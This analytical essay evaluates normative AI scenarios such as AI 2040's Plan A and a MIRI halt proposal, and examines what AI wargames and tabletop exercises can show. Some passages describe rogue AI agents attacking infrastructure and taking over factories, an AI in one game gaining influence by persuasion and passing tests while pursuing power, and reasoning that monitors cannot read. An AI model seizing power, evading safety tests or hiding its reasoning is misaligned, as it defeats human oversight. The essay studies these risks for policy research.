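The plan succeeds only 12 percent of the time and is still worth trying. If failing at the third step meant a loss of 200 instead of 40, that outcome would contribute −16 and the expected result would be a loss of 6. A scenario describing only the successful path would be the same as before, because neither the chance of success nor the future at the end has changed. With these chances, the plan stops being worthwhile once the loss from failing at the third step exceeds 125.

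Late failures often do more damage than early ones, because by then people have given up other options. Being able to back out can therefore be worth more than a better chance of success. Suppose planners can tell before the third step whether it will fail, and can abandon the plan at a loss of 10 if it will. The expected gain is then 12 − 2 − 0.8 = 9.2, even if a failed third step would have meant a loss of 200.

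A positive expected gain is also not enough to justify a recommendation, because another option may have a larger one. A modest measure that has a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 and otherwise changes nothing has an expected gain of 9, which beats the original plan's 6.8. And because the figures compare each outcome with not starting, a plan that often ends badly can still be the best available if doing nothing would end worse.

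Carrying out part of a good plan can be worse than carrying out none of it. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general version of this in their theory of the second best. If one condition of the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable. Suppose a single firm makes a chemical. Buyers will pay $10 a tonne for the first tonnes, and the price falls by a dollar for each further million tonnes sold. Each tonne costs $2 to make and does $4 of damage through pollution, so society gains only from tonnes that buyers value at more than $6, which are the first four million. The monopolist maximises its profit by selling exactly four million tonnes, and society gains $8 million. If the government breaks up the monopoly and competition drives the price down to $2, sales rise to eight million tonnes, and the net loss on the extra tonnes cancels the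 whole gain. The best outcome requires both competition and a pollution tax, but here competition without the tax is worse than having neither.

So a scenario in which everything on a list happens is not a reason to do whichever items on the list are politically easy.

### Scenario scrutiny

In a 2025 essay, AI Futures Project coined the term "scenario scrutiny" for the kind of test that exposed the weak point of a liability law in the world of *AI 2027*. If a policy's supporters can't write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, that is "a big red flag". A policy that passes this test may still be bad.

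The test can also show that a proposal has no content. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may try to write the scenario and find they have no idea what the institution would do. Or it can expose a bad analogy. Retraining programmes helped workers displaced by earlier machines, but anyone writing a scenario in which they help workers displaced by general AI has to say which jobs the workers would retrain for, and how long it would be before AI could do those too. The essayist Gwern similarly asks people who want the United States to beat China to AGI what it would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage the Chinese projects, sell China access, or enjoy the growth until China catches up, and the goal of winning the race leaves that choice open.

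The essay's most useful question is whether the story's world is in equilibrium, meaning that no actor could do better by acting differently. A writer whose story has two countries sign a treaty should ask how each would try to escape it. One reader objected that this assumes too much calculation, because governments also act on pique and whim, and gave American tariffs as an example. Under the essay's test, a story can include actors who misjudge their interests, but the writer should explain why they do.

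Failing to find a plausible story in which a policy works can be stronger evidence than finding one. Suppose a policy has a 50 percent chance of being good, and a capable writer can find such a story for 90 percent of good policies and 60 percent of bad ones. Finding a story then raises the chance that the policy is good to 60 percent, while failing to find one lowers it to 20 percent. This asymmetry depends on the writer being able to find stories for most good policies. A writer who knows little about diplomacy may miss the stories in which a treaty works, and that failure would reflect the writer's lack of knowledge more than a flaw in the treaty.

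AI Futures Project acknowledges several drawbacks of writing scenarios. A story doesn't show which parts its writer is sure of, since nobody writes "then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". It also doesn't show which details the argument needs, so debates can get stuck on trivia. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, and writing one can make the writer more confident while parts of the story remain confused. The project thinks the biggest risk is that people fixate on one scenario. A policy fitted closely to that future may fail in others, so the project wants many stories with different starting points.

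The test is also fair only if it is applied to rival policies. A detailed scenario exposes flaws that would stay hidden if the policy were only a slogan. But readers may prefer the detailed plan simply because they can picture it.

### The deal in *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to put a recommendation through this test. In the launch post, the team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction" and says the plan is "plausible enough to aim for". In the scenario, governments intervene to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

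Daniel Kokotajlo explained the plot in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from the same month. In the scenario, the world looks much like 2026 until 2028, but with more capable AI agents and richer companies. AI then becomes the dominant issue in the American presidential election, and the new president has five options, which the team labels by letter.

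- **Plan D** (for "default" or "do nothing") lets the companies race.
- **Plan C** adds regulation, but only as much as the United States can afford without losing its lead over China.
- **Plan B** does the same while sabotaging Chinese AI.
- **Plan S** shuts development down.
- **Plan A** is a deal with China to slow it.

The team wrote short scenarios for the other four. In those for B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States will not let China verify US compliance.

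Plan A has four principles. The first is to buy time by forbidding AI systems to improve themselves at high speed. The second is to publish nearly all frontier research, including how companies train their models, while keeping customers' conversations private. The third is to let other companies and countries catch up. The fourth is to make the progress reversible, so that if the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power the other has built since the deal began.

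In the scenario, AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while the two governments set up monitoring, then resumes under a ceiling that they raise together. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's writers, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the change should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast* dates a second pause to 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and the economy can double every year. Governments sell permits for computing power and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. In 2040, once researchers are confident that AI shares human aims, governments give the AI systems control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

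### Is the plan worth having?

The team's case for Plan A depends on every alternative being worse, because Kokotajlo estimates that the plan would still carry roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Faster growth and a dividend would not justify that risk. Kokotajlo believes that every alternative is worse. He thinks that in a race people would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that even if they kept control, a handful of companies or officials might end up holding most of the world's power.

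The recommendation therefore depends on a forecast. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away has no reason to accept inspectors in every large data centre now. Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the plan seriously without endorsing it, argues in his survey of objections, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and say so.

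The team also has to explain why it doesn't propose going slower. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, gives three main reasons. First, agreements between rivals break down. The START treaties on nuclear arms held for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, China might hide a small share of its chips and, given a decade or more, use them to build a dangerous system. Third, chips and algorithms improve until a university laboratory could train a dangerous AI, and then no inspector could find every project. These reasons support using the time within a decade or two, but not 2040 in particular.

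Alexander offers Plan A as a minimum standard, arguing that voters should ask whether a politician's alternative leads anywhere as good and demand better if it doesn't. This is a fair challenge to people who have no idea where their policies lead. But comparing the ending of Plan A with the likely result of a modest law is like comparing the gain of 100 in the three-step example with the modest measure's 9. The law's likely result should be compared with what Plan A would deliver on average, including the cases in which it fails.

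Parts of the story have little to do with avoiding disaster. Kokotajlo reports that many readers were alarmed by its ending, in which technology transforms human life. A reader can want the slowdown but reject that ending or the handover to AI systems. The goal of not losing control is much more widely shared than the goal of a world in which few people work, so more people have reason to accept the plan's early steps than its later ones.

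### Can anyone follow the path?

The technical part of the case is fairly strong. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide. Alexander reports the team's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of the chips. Kokotajlo estimates that the first generation of monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and that later hardware would cost between 0.1 and 1 percent of the price of each new data centre. Governments could begin without new technology by sending people to check that the machines are switched off, but customers would be unable to use them during the six to eighteen months it takes to install monitors.

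In the scenario's politics, America is wise and foresightful "by narrative fiat", in Alexander's words, while every other country pursues its own interests, including by cheating. This is a sensible way to write advice for America, but the team still has to predict China's answer. It expects China to agree because China also fears losing control and, being behind, would be better off with an enforced tie.

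The stipulation is harder to justify over a longer period. The United States will hold at least two more presidential elections between 2029 and 2040, and a new president can abandon a predecessor's agreement, which is how the United States left the deal with Iran in 2018. The person who takes the team's advice in 2029 can't ensure that later presidents will act wisely, so the plan needs a forecast of how they will behave.

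The team gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. A member of the project, replying to a comment on Mowshowitz's survey, put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040 at about 50 percent. Together, these estimates imply a 2.5 to 10 percent chance that governments make such a deal and keep it in good order until 2040. The low chance of adoption is not an objection to the advice, because the advice is meant to raise that chance. The 50 percent risk of the deal breaking down matters more, because anyone who takes the advice will face it.

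Mowshowitz argues that what looks impossible can change quickly. Almost nobody in January 2020 expected governments to confine people to their homes and send out trillions in cash. The example shows that political limits move in a crisis, but it is weaker evidence that they will move towards this particular deal, because people remember the seemingly impossible things that happened and forget the many more that didn't. Alexander makes a more modest argument, citing Milton Friedman's view that political change comes in crises and that people with a plausible plan ready get to shape it. This is a reason to write the plan even if it is unlikely to be adopted.

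The deal's 2029 starting date is now a problem. In the story, that is a year before AI research becomes fully automated. At the time of the July interview, the midpoint of Kokotajlo's forecast for that event was the end of 2028, and in November the team thought that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. On these forecasts, the scenario's president would take office after the event the plan is meant to prevent. The recommendation can still hold if governments act sooner, but then the advice is for people already in office, and the election that creates the political will in the story comes too late.

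### Which parts do its writers want?

Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the plan for the team, calls the result an "optimistic forecast". Mowshowitz reports Ngo's objection that readers can't tell which events the team hopes for and which it included for realism. Ngo would prefer a slower handover to AI systems than the story depicts, as would Mowshowitz, who says the team agrees.

A reader who finds a smaller dividend for foreigners in a normative scenario might conclude that the team that wrote it recommends this, that it would happen, or that it is the most American voters would tolerate. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and only the first needs a moral defence.

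Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team had seen the problem before publication and could have done more about it. Everything in the story except the main recommendations is meant as a prediction of what would follow from them. A supplement on the plan's assumptions separates the recommendations from the predictions. Statements by Kokotajlo and Alexander allow a rough classification of some parts.

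| Part of the story | Status |
|---|---|
| A US–China deal that each side can verify | Recommended |
| Publishing nearly all frontier AI research | Recommended, though Kokotajlo thinks it is probably the least likely part |
| American leaders make good decisions | Assumed |
| China agrees to the deal | Predicted, if the United States offers it |
| Talks with China come before strict American rules | Depicted, but Kokotajlo now prefers the opposite order |
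| Foreigners receive a smaller dividend than Americans | Predicted. Kokotajlo would want equal payments in the long run |
| Superintelligence follows soon after the handover | Chosen for the flow of the story, according to Alexander, who would accept waiting until 2100 |

The last row is awkward because the date in the title is what most people will remember of the plan. Ngo advised the team to remove the dates. Mowshowitz defends them, arguing that a story without dates would look evasive and that any story has to choose one path among many. Both points are fair, but neither helps readers work out what the team is asking for. Marking each event in the text as wanted, conceded or expected would help, and the story would lose only some of its charm.

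Kokotajlo's change of mind about the order of events shows that a normative scenario can mislead even when its writers are careful. He now favors regulating American companies first, which would bring immediate benefits and show China that the United States was serious. It would also let China catch up a little, but he considers this a minor drawback. A government that treated the published sequence as a recommendation would be following advice that its main advocate has withdrawn.

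In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, another member of the team said that AI systems might solve the remaining philosophical problems for us, but conceded that making them capable of this could be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. This matters because the story ends by giving AI systems authority, and the whole outcome depends on that step.

### Objections to the deal

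The deal specifies how each country could destroy the other's computing power, but gives little detail on how they would settle disputes before doing so. Kokotajlo describes countries seeing what the others are doing and then arguing, bargaining and threatening, case by case. Governments might hesitate to give a rival power over their economy on those terms. Kokotajlo hopes a more formal process would develop, and insists that the plan creates no global regulator because each country regulates its own companies. This avoids placing too much power in one body, but leaves open who decides whether a training run is dangerous if the two governments disagree.

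China may also refuse a deal that keeps it behind. Mowshowitz cites commentators who think that Beijing might accept equality but not permanent American superiority, and that Washington would insist on staying ahead. Alexander says China would gain from an enforced tie, while Kokotajlo says the United States keeps its lead in computing power throughout. The team's two explanations are in some tension, but they can both be true, since one country could have more AI systems even if both faced the same limit on what those systems can do. It is uncertain whether China would regard that as a tie, and Mowshowitz concedes that there may be no terms both countries would accept.

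Cheating has been studied most closely. The team estimates that a competent Chinese effort, started a year before the deal, could secretly obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power. It estimates about a 10 percent chance that a hidden project reaches the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected. A sceptical reader doubted that the world could keep millions of expert-level AI systems for years without losing control of them, regardless of inspections. The team replied that the legal AI systems would be constantly monitored, and that an illegal project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal.

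Publishing research makes cheating easier. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* very roughly estimates that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects if companies published almost everything, compared with 14 percent if researchers were sealed inside secure sites. The team still prefers publication because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. Officials who can consult only the companies' staff will hear from people with a stake in the answer, whereas outside experts could check published safety arguments.

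Publication would also change companies' incentives. Many AI systems now write out their reasoning in words that people can monitor. A company might gain an advantage from a design whose reasoning nobody can read, so each has a motive to try it before its rivals do. If every discovery became public at once, such a design would reduce safety without giving the company an advantage. Private audits would bring the motive back. The theory of the second best calls for this kind of analysis, which asks what happens to the rest of the plan when governments adopt a weaker version of one part. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought that more normal auditing would probably be enough.

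The most serious objection is that the deal could collapse. While it holds, the world keeps building data centres but restrains research. If it then fails, governments could use all that hardware in the race, and Kokotajlo estimates there could be ten or even a hundred times as much of it. Tom Davidson, another critic, calls this "dry tinder". The team's fourth principle responds to this objection by having each side either hold switches that disable the other's new data centres or build its own where the other can reach them, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo thinks a failed deal would then leave the world no worse off than if nobody had tried.

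That makes the ability to back out as important as it was in the three-step example. Backing out also does more economic damage as the plan succeeds. If computing power doubles every year, after five years 31 of every 32 units would have been added since the deal, and most of the economy would run on them. Destroying them in 2031 would be a setback, but destroying them in 2036 might cause a depression. A government could well decide to protect its data centres instead. In *Additional Research for Plan A*, a member of the project suggests studying a version that limits computing power instead of algorithms, which would leave a smaller and less dangerous stock of hardware and be easier to enforce.

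The more dangerous the present course is, the less this objection should matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the deal has a 50 percent chance of holding, and that catastrophe has a 5 percent chance if it does. Someone who thinks the present course has a 60 percent chance of ending in catastrophe should prefer the deal even if its collapse made catastrophe certain, because the overall risk under the deal would be 52.5 percent. Someone who puts the risk of the present course at 10 percent should prefer the deal only if the risk after a collapse is below 15 percent.

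### A halt instead of a slowdown

Other normative works share the starting point but recommend a different path. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, also proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would cap the number of calculations used to train any AI system, check compliance by tracking chips, and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using current AI systems. MIRI says the halt would have to last until development can proceed safely, which could take decades.

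MIRI's goal needs less defence than that of *AI 2040*, because almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, and accepting that goal doesn't require approving of a citizens' dividend or a handover to AI. The dangers MIRI lists are a reason to prefer either a halt or a slowdown to a race, so recommending a halt also requires comparing it with a slowdown.

The two plans differ mainly over how long an agreement between rivals can last. If it will probably fail within twenty years, a halt wastes that time and leaves people facing the same danger with little more knowledge. If it can last for fifty, there is no need to build human-level AI in the 2030s and rely on guards to contain it. Kokotajlo agrees that evidence for stable agreements lasting decades would be a strong argument for something much closer to a shutdown. Kokotajlo also prefers the slowdown because governments could keep the legal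 projects ahead of any secret one, and people would enjoy the benefits of AI in the meantime.

Alexander's examples of broken agreements don't settle the matter. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, although North Korea left and a few countries never joined. A systematic study of how long arms agreements have lasted, and what ended them, would help more in choosing between the two plans than adding detail to either scenario.

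The comparison is also uneven for now. *Additional Research for Plan A* points out that nobody has publicly worked through any of the alternatives in nearly as much depth, and asks for competing scenarios. Until people write them, readers will know the weaknesses of Plan A much better than those of a halt, and should not count this difference against Plan A.

Some early steps need not wait for the answer. Both plans need governments to know where the chips are. Kokotajlo also wants governments to hire AI experts and protect whistleblowers, and companies to prepare the devices that would let rivals check each other's data centres. These measures cost little compared with the deal itself, would be useful under either plan, and would leave nobody worse off if talks with China never began.

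## What do AI wargames and tabletop exercises show?

*AI 2040* depends on how China would answer an American offer to slow AI down. No government has made such an offer, so there is no precedent to study. Planners can instead have people play the two governments, present the offer and watch what they decide. A wargame in which the players mainly talk through a crisis is called a tabletop exercise.

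Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, uses the analyst and game designer Peter Perla's definition of a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare that uses no actual military forces and in which the players' decisions and the course of events affect each other. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, lists the elements as human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. AI exercises often involve no war but work the same way.

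### What one run can show

A run, or one playing of the game, records what particular players chose when they faced a particular prompt under particular rules. The designers supply the prompt, the consequences and usually a list of options, and the players respond with choices, questions and objections. Anything the designers put in beforehand can't be a finding. For example, playing a scenario in which a rogue AI spreads through the world's computers within a week is no evidence that a real one could.

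A single run of a wargame is enough to show that a plan has left something out. In a game run by the AI Futures Project, missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's stock of AI chips, which made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, even more important. Suppose the world has 100 units of chips and Taiwan makes 4 more each month. If strikes destroy 80 units, Taiwan's monthly production rises from 4 to 20 percent of the stock. This arithmetic holds outside the game too, but a planner whose scenario ends with the strike could easily miss it.

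A run of a wargame can't show how often something would happen or whether the players chose well. If the players subsidise an AI company and the facilitator then announces that the company has won the race, that result comes from the facilitator's assumption that subsidies work.

Some wargamers value games mainly for their effect on the players. Perla and McGrady argue in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011) that a successful game prepares its players for real decisions. A minister who has spent two hours on an imaginary rogue AI may react faster to a real one, even if the scenario was improbable. Testing this would require comparing officials who have and have not played. Players may also learn the wrong lesson, because they absorb the designers' assumptions about consequences.

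### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND runs a series of short games called the Day After AGI exercises. It had earlier used the same method to study nuclear proliferation, and then a crisis, described in its *Strategic Information Warfare*, in which an enemy attacks information systems. The AGI scenarios include Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift. By autumn 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, with more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 to 14 players per two-hour run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now counts hundreds of runs.

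Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", but also calls the records "a growing empirical base". The records are not evidence about which crises will come, but they may be evidence about how people reason in such a crisis, which would make the two descriptions compatible.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from four groups that played the Robot Insurgency exercise over two months from spring 2025. Each game has ten to 16 players, who need no preparation. They act as the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on security crises, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it.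 In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are taking over factories. In each turn, the players discuss their options and make a recommendation to the president, while a notetaker records the discussion.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so the players wanted a way to identify an attacker quickly.

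Attribution mattered in the game because the designers hid the attacker's identity and then revealed it. The players explained that a wrong guess would be so damaging because the best response to one suspect would rule out the best response to the other. An analyst can examine that claim without the game by asking whether the United States could mobilise around Taiwan and still get Chinese help. The players also named measures that would be useful regardless of who was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres.

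Most of the other results are things players wanted, such as a list of the infrastructure most at risk, ways to shut down particular machines instead of all of them, and a back channel to China. Smith and colleagues usually word these as what participants said or wanted. Players also judged that the government was poor at shutting down connected machines, and they may well be right, since some of them had worked at senior levels. But players can't phone an agency during a two-hour session, so they may ask for a list that already exists. Their request is a good reason to ask the agency whether it has one. Some of the needs in the report were never stated outright, because notetakers also recorded what a discussion implied.

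Smith and colleagues will not judge which policies are best until they have run a single scenario enough times to identify trends. They plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with better-developed options, and perhaps with players who can trace the attack quickly. Their caution is sensible, but while more runs would show more precisely which policy players prefer, they could not show whether that policy would stop a rogue AI, because that depends on facts about computers, networks and governments that the game takes as given.

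### How much a handful of runs says about frequency

Suppose that in four runs no group recommends a nuclear strike. If the groups are independent and each has the same probability *p* of recommending one, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁴, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 53 percent. So four runs without a strike rule out only rates above 53 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For *n* runs without a strike, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. Other AI exercises have had more runs, including roughly 25 that the AI Futures Project held while writing *AI 2027* and 43 of another game, Intelligence Rising.

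| Exercise | Runs | Highest rate consistent with never seeing an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 53% |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 39% |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 26% |
| Exercises for *AI 2027* | about 25 | 11% |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | 7% |

The same arithmetic applies to outcomes that occur in every group. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to attack the rogue AI, but even if only 47 percent of groups wanted to, all four would do so one time in twenty. Two of the four discussed how the public would react, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 93 percent for that rate. Players in one group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they were planning to use. This is one of the best ideas in the report, and its value doesn't depend on how many groups raised it.

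Real runs are also less independent than the formula assumes. The four Robot Insurgency groups had 50 members in total and differed greatly in makeup. Ten of the 14 people in the first were senior analysts, nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts, and all 11 in the fourth were current or former government officials. The designers also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

Counting players instead of groups overstates the number of independent opinions, because people in the same group influence each other. If *N* players sit in groups of *m*, and views within a group have a correlation of *r*, the players count as about *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent opinions. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the 119 players in the ten Viral Uplift groups would count as about 18.

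Even a tight bound on how often players start wars applies only to the game. If nobody starts a war in 43 runs, then players like these, under the same rules, would start one less than about 7 percent of the time. Applying that bound to governments would require showing that the game reproduces the pressures that push governments into wars.

### Players' views and facts about the world

In the Two Moonshots exercise, players first hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has reached AGI and asks Washington for support. Over six runs, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' advice depended on their beliefs about who would gain from being first. Players who thought whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive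 measures, some of which would bypass normal government procedures. Players who worried more about safety were more willing to give up an advantage over China in return for an understanding with it.

Predd and colleagues rightly present these as findings about the players. They do not show whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, which the players wanted the government to be able to assess, but they do link disagreement about racing to disagreement about that advantage. If officials disagree about racing because they disagree about the advantage, research on how quickly a rival could catch up would help them more than another debate about racing. But favouring confrontation could also make people more likely to believe in the advantage.

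Players in Two Moonshots often advocated more investment and looser energy regulation. They had just heard about a huge Chinese programme, so their advice shows how they respond to a race but provides little evidence about whether America is in one.

The same difficulty arises in Viral Uplift, a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while governments and armed groups rush to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* that players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. People who have just played through a pandemic will probably rank early warning above, say, defences against fraud. The ranking shows which measure they prefer once a virus is loose, but a government dividing its budget would have to compare that danger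 with others. Players also debated whether AI merely helps people who make biological weapons or changes the threat altogether. The prompt had already settled that question for the game, but answering it in the real world requires laboratory evidence and intelligence.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, had 15 to 20 senior officials play a cabinet in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials faced criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the state had helped to fund, for cyberattacks. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. This is fairly good evidence that their governments would lose time in a real attack, because it shows what the officials did rather than what they said afterwards,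 and because people like them would handle such an attack.

Shamir and colleagues also write that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Each session had only one cabinet, so nobody negotiated with another government. The claim must therefore rest on the scenario or on the officials' experience, and their experience is the better evidence.

Players in all these games want more information, such as who launched an attack, whether a company's claim about AGI is true, or how dangerous a model is. RAND plans to look for such trends across scenarios, and this one looks like a strong candidate. However, in all the scenarios a crisis arrives by surprise and important facts are missing, so players will ask for information. A scenario in which officials know exactly what is happening but still can't agree would show whether information is what they lack most.

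RAND sometimes combines games with other methods. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five tabletop exercises, a literature review and interviews with people in business and civil society to study how those groups could reduce the risks of AI. In such a study, players can raise a possibility and practitioners can tell the researchers whether it would work.

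### Changing one thing at a time

Political scientists use wargames to study events that are rare or hard to observe, such as nuclear crises. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, distinguish using games to develop a theory from using them to test one. Exploratory games suit theory development because players are free to surprise the designers. To test a theory, researchers need several groups to play versions that differ in a single respect. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues think wargames have more ecological validity than many other methods, meaning that the players' situation more closely resembles the one the researchers want to understand.

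RAND could turn its plan for Robot Insurgency into an experiment by randomly choosing half the groups to be able to trace the attack at once, then counting how many groups in each half choose to cooperate with China. With only eight groups, a large difference could easily arise by chance. Suppose three of the four groups with the capability cooperate, and one of the four without it. If the capability made no difference and four of the eight groups were going to cooperate anyway, at least three of those four would land in the half with the capability 24 percent of the time. With 20 groups in each half and the same proportions, 15 against 5, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent. Forty groups of 12 would require 480 players, which a programme that has already held hundreds of runs could manage if it kept the scenario the same throughout.

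The wargaming community has not always welcomed such designs. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, say that its "guild-like communities" have often resisted advances in social science. They use the International Crisis Wargame to argue for experimental wargaming. On the other side, an essay in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks complains that the Pentagon has treated analysis as "a mantra of truth" since the 1960s, and that the word "analytical" lends games an objectivity they don't have.

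To count choices, researchers usually need a fixed list of options, which stops players from proposing something nobody had thought of. Such a list would have had no option for the remark about compromised telephone networks. It makes sense to run exploratory games first, then experiments that use the options players suggested. Even then, an experiment shows only that a change in the game caused a change in the players' choices. If the designers stipulate that the tracing is always correct, the result won't apply to a government whose tracing is right seven times in ten.

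### Races in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising started in 2018 as a free-form exercise and was given firmer rules in 2019. Participants play states, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. Three facilitators have drawn lessons from the 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, including that AI races are destabilising.

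The games can't show that there will be a race, because every team starts in one. Whether the race ends badly depends on the penalty for rushing, which the rules and facilitators set. For example, a company that skips its safety work might gain a turn but run a one-in-six risk of disaster. If five companies skip it, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or 60 percent. With a one-in-sixty risk, the chance would be 8 percent. Players might race equally hard under both rules, but only the first would convince them that races are destabilising.

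The claim may be true, and there are good arguments for it, but they have to come from outside the game. A company that fears losing its lead has a motive to cut corners, and researchers can study that motive in other industries.

The players' own behaviour is more informative, such as whether they seek an agreement in a race whose dangers they know, and whether they keep it once a rival seems to be cheating. The designers leave these choices to the players, but the definition of winning still influences them. A team whose only goal is to build the most powerful AI will behave differently from one that also has to avoid a catastrophe. Facilitators could run the same game with different goals. If teams kept racing when cooperation put them at no disadvantage, the rules would be a weaker explanation for the racing.

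The lessons also depend on three people's judgement. Someone who has watched dozens of games notices patterns that no single player could. But people remember dramatic games better than dull ones, and a facilitator who recalls how often recklessness led to disaster is partly remembering their own rulings that it did. Outsiders could use whatever records survive to count how often agreements collapsed and what came first. There may still be no single rate to estimate from the 43 games, because players in 2020 had never seen ChatGPT and nearly all players in 2024 would have used something like it.

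### The game behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project designed its own exercises and wrote *AI 2027*, so a game that ended the way the story does would not independently support it. The games could still help the writers, because players could suggest moves the writers had missed and object when the story required a government to act against its interests.

In recent versions of the game, players take the roles of governments, leading AI companies, AI safety workers and the AI itself. The AI player draws the AI's goals from a distribution in which some goals match what people want, some conflict with it and some are mixtures. The designers therefore decide in advance how often the AI starts out hostile. Play shows whether people notice a hostile AI and what they do about it.

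Two of these games differed mainly in which country's government was unusually competent and worried about AI. In the first, as in Plan A, it was the American government, which arranged an international pause. China made a counterproposal, but even trading partners such as Brazil would not back it for fear of opposing the United States. The humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", it was the Chinese government, and the AIs won easily. The explanation that emerged from play was that China had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unwilling to stop.

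This is a plausible account of bargaining power, and it supports the decision to address Plan A to Washington. But the comparison consists of only two runs. If the humans had an even chance in both versions, one win and one loss would come up half the time. Kokotajlo also thought China could have played more boldly. If so, the result depended partly on who played China. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence. China might do better with five years to bargain, and a government reading the result now may have more or less time than the players did.

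In "Optimal China", the AI gained influence largely by persuasion, well before it was superhuman at it. How persuasive an AI is in a game depends on what the players and facilitators allow, and one participant doubted that real systems would be as effective. But the game also showed a weakness in testing that doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI is. The fictional companies tested their AI for flagrantly bad actions, and it passed because it pursued power within certain ethical limits. Real companies can ask whether their own tests would catch such a system. The game also included a dispute over who physically controlled a company's computers and so could write the AI's standing instructions. A real company can settle that question before a crisis with little effort.

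### Language models as players

Researchers increasingly give the roles to language models because a model can play a thousand times overnight. Schneider's definition of a wargame requires human players, so it excludes these exercises. If an outcome never occurred in a thousand independent runs, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its rate would be 0.3 percent, compared with 53 percent after four runs. But that limit would apply only to one model under one set of instructions.

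Researchers can test whether language models behave like people in wargames. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared expert players with language models in a wargame of two moves and 21 possible actions. The two agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest, and the differences depended on which model was playing. The models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they chose also changed with the instructions. Their results also depended on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or simply state the team's decision. In the written discussions, the simulated players hardly interacted, and the models could not reflect differences in players' backgrounds and personal preferences.

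Those models date from early 2024. Today's are far more capable, but that doesn't make them better stand-ins for people, since a stronger player may choose moves that no cabinet would. A researcher can find out which half of the actions a model gets right only by also running the game with people. Using models instead of people can save effort only in later, similar games, and only if the match with people holds up there, which nobody should assume.

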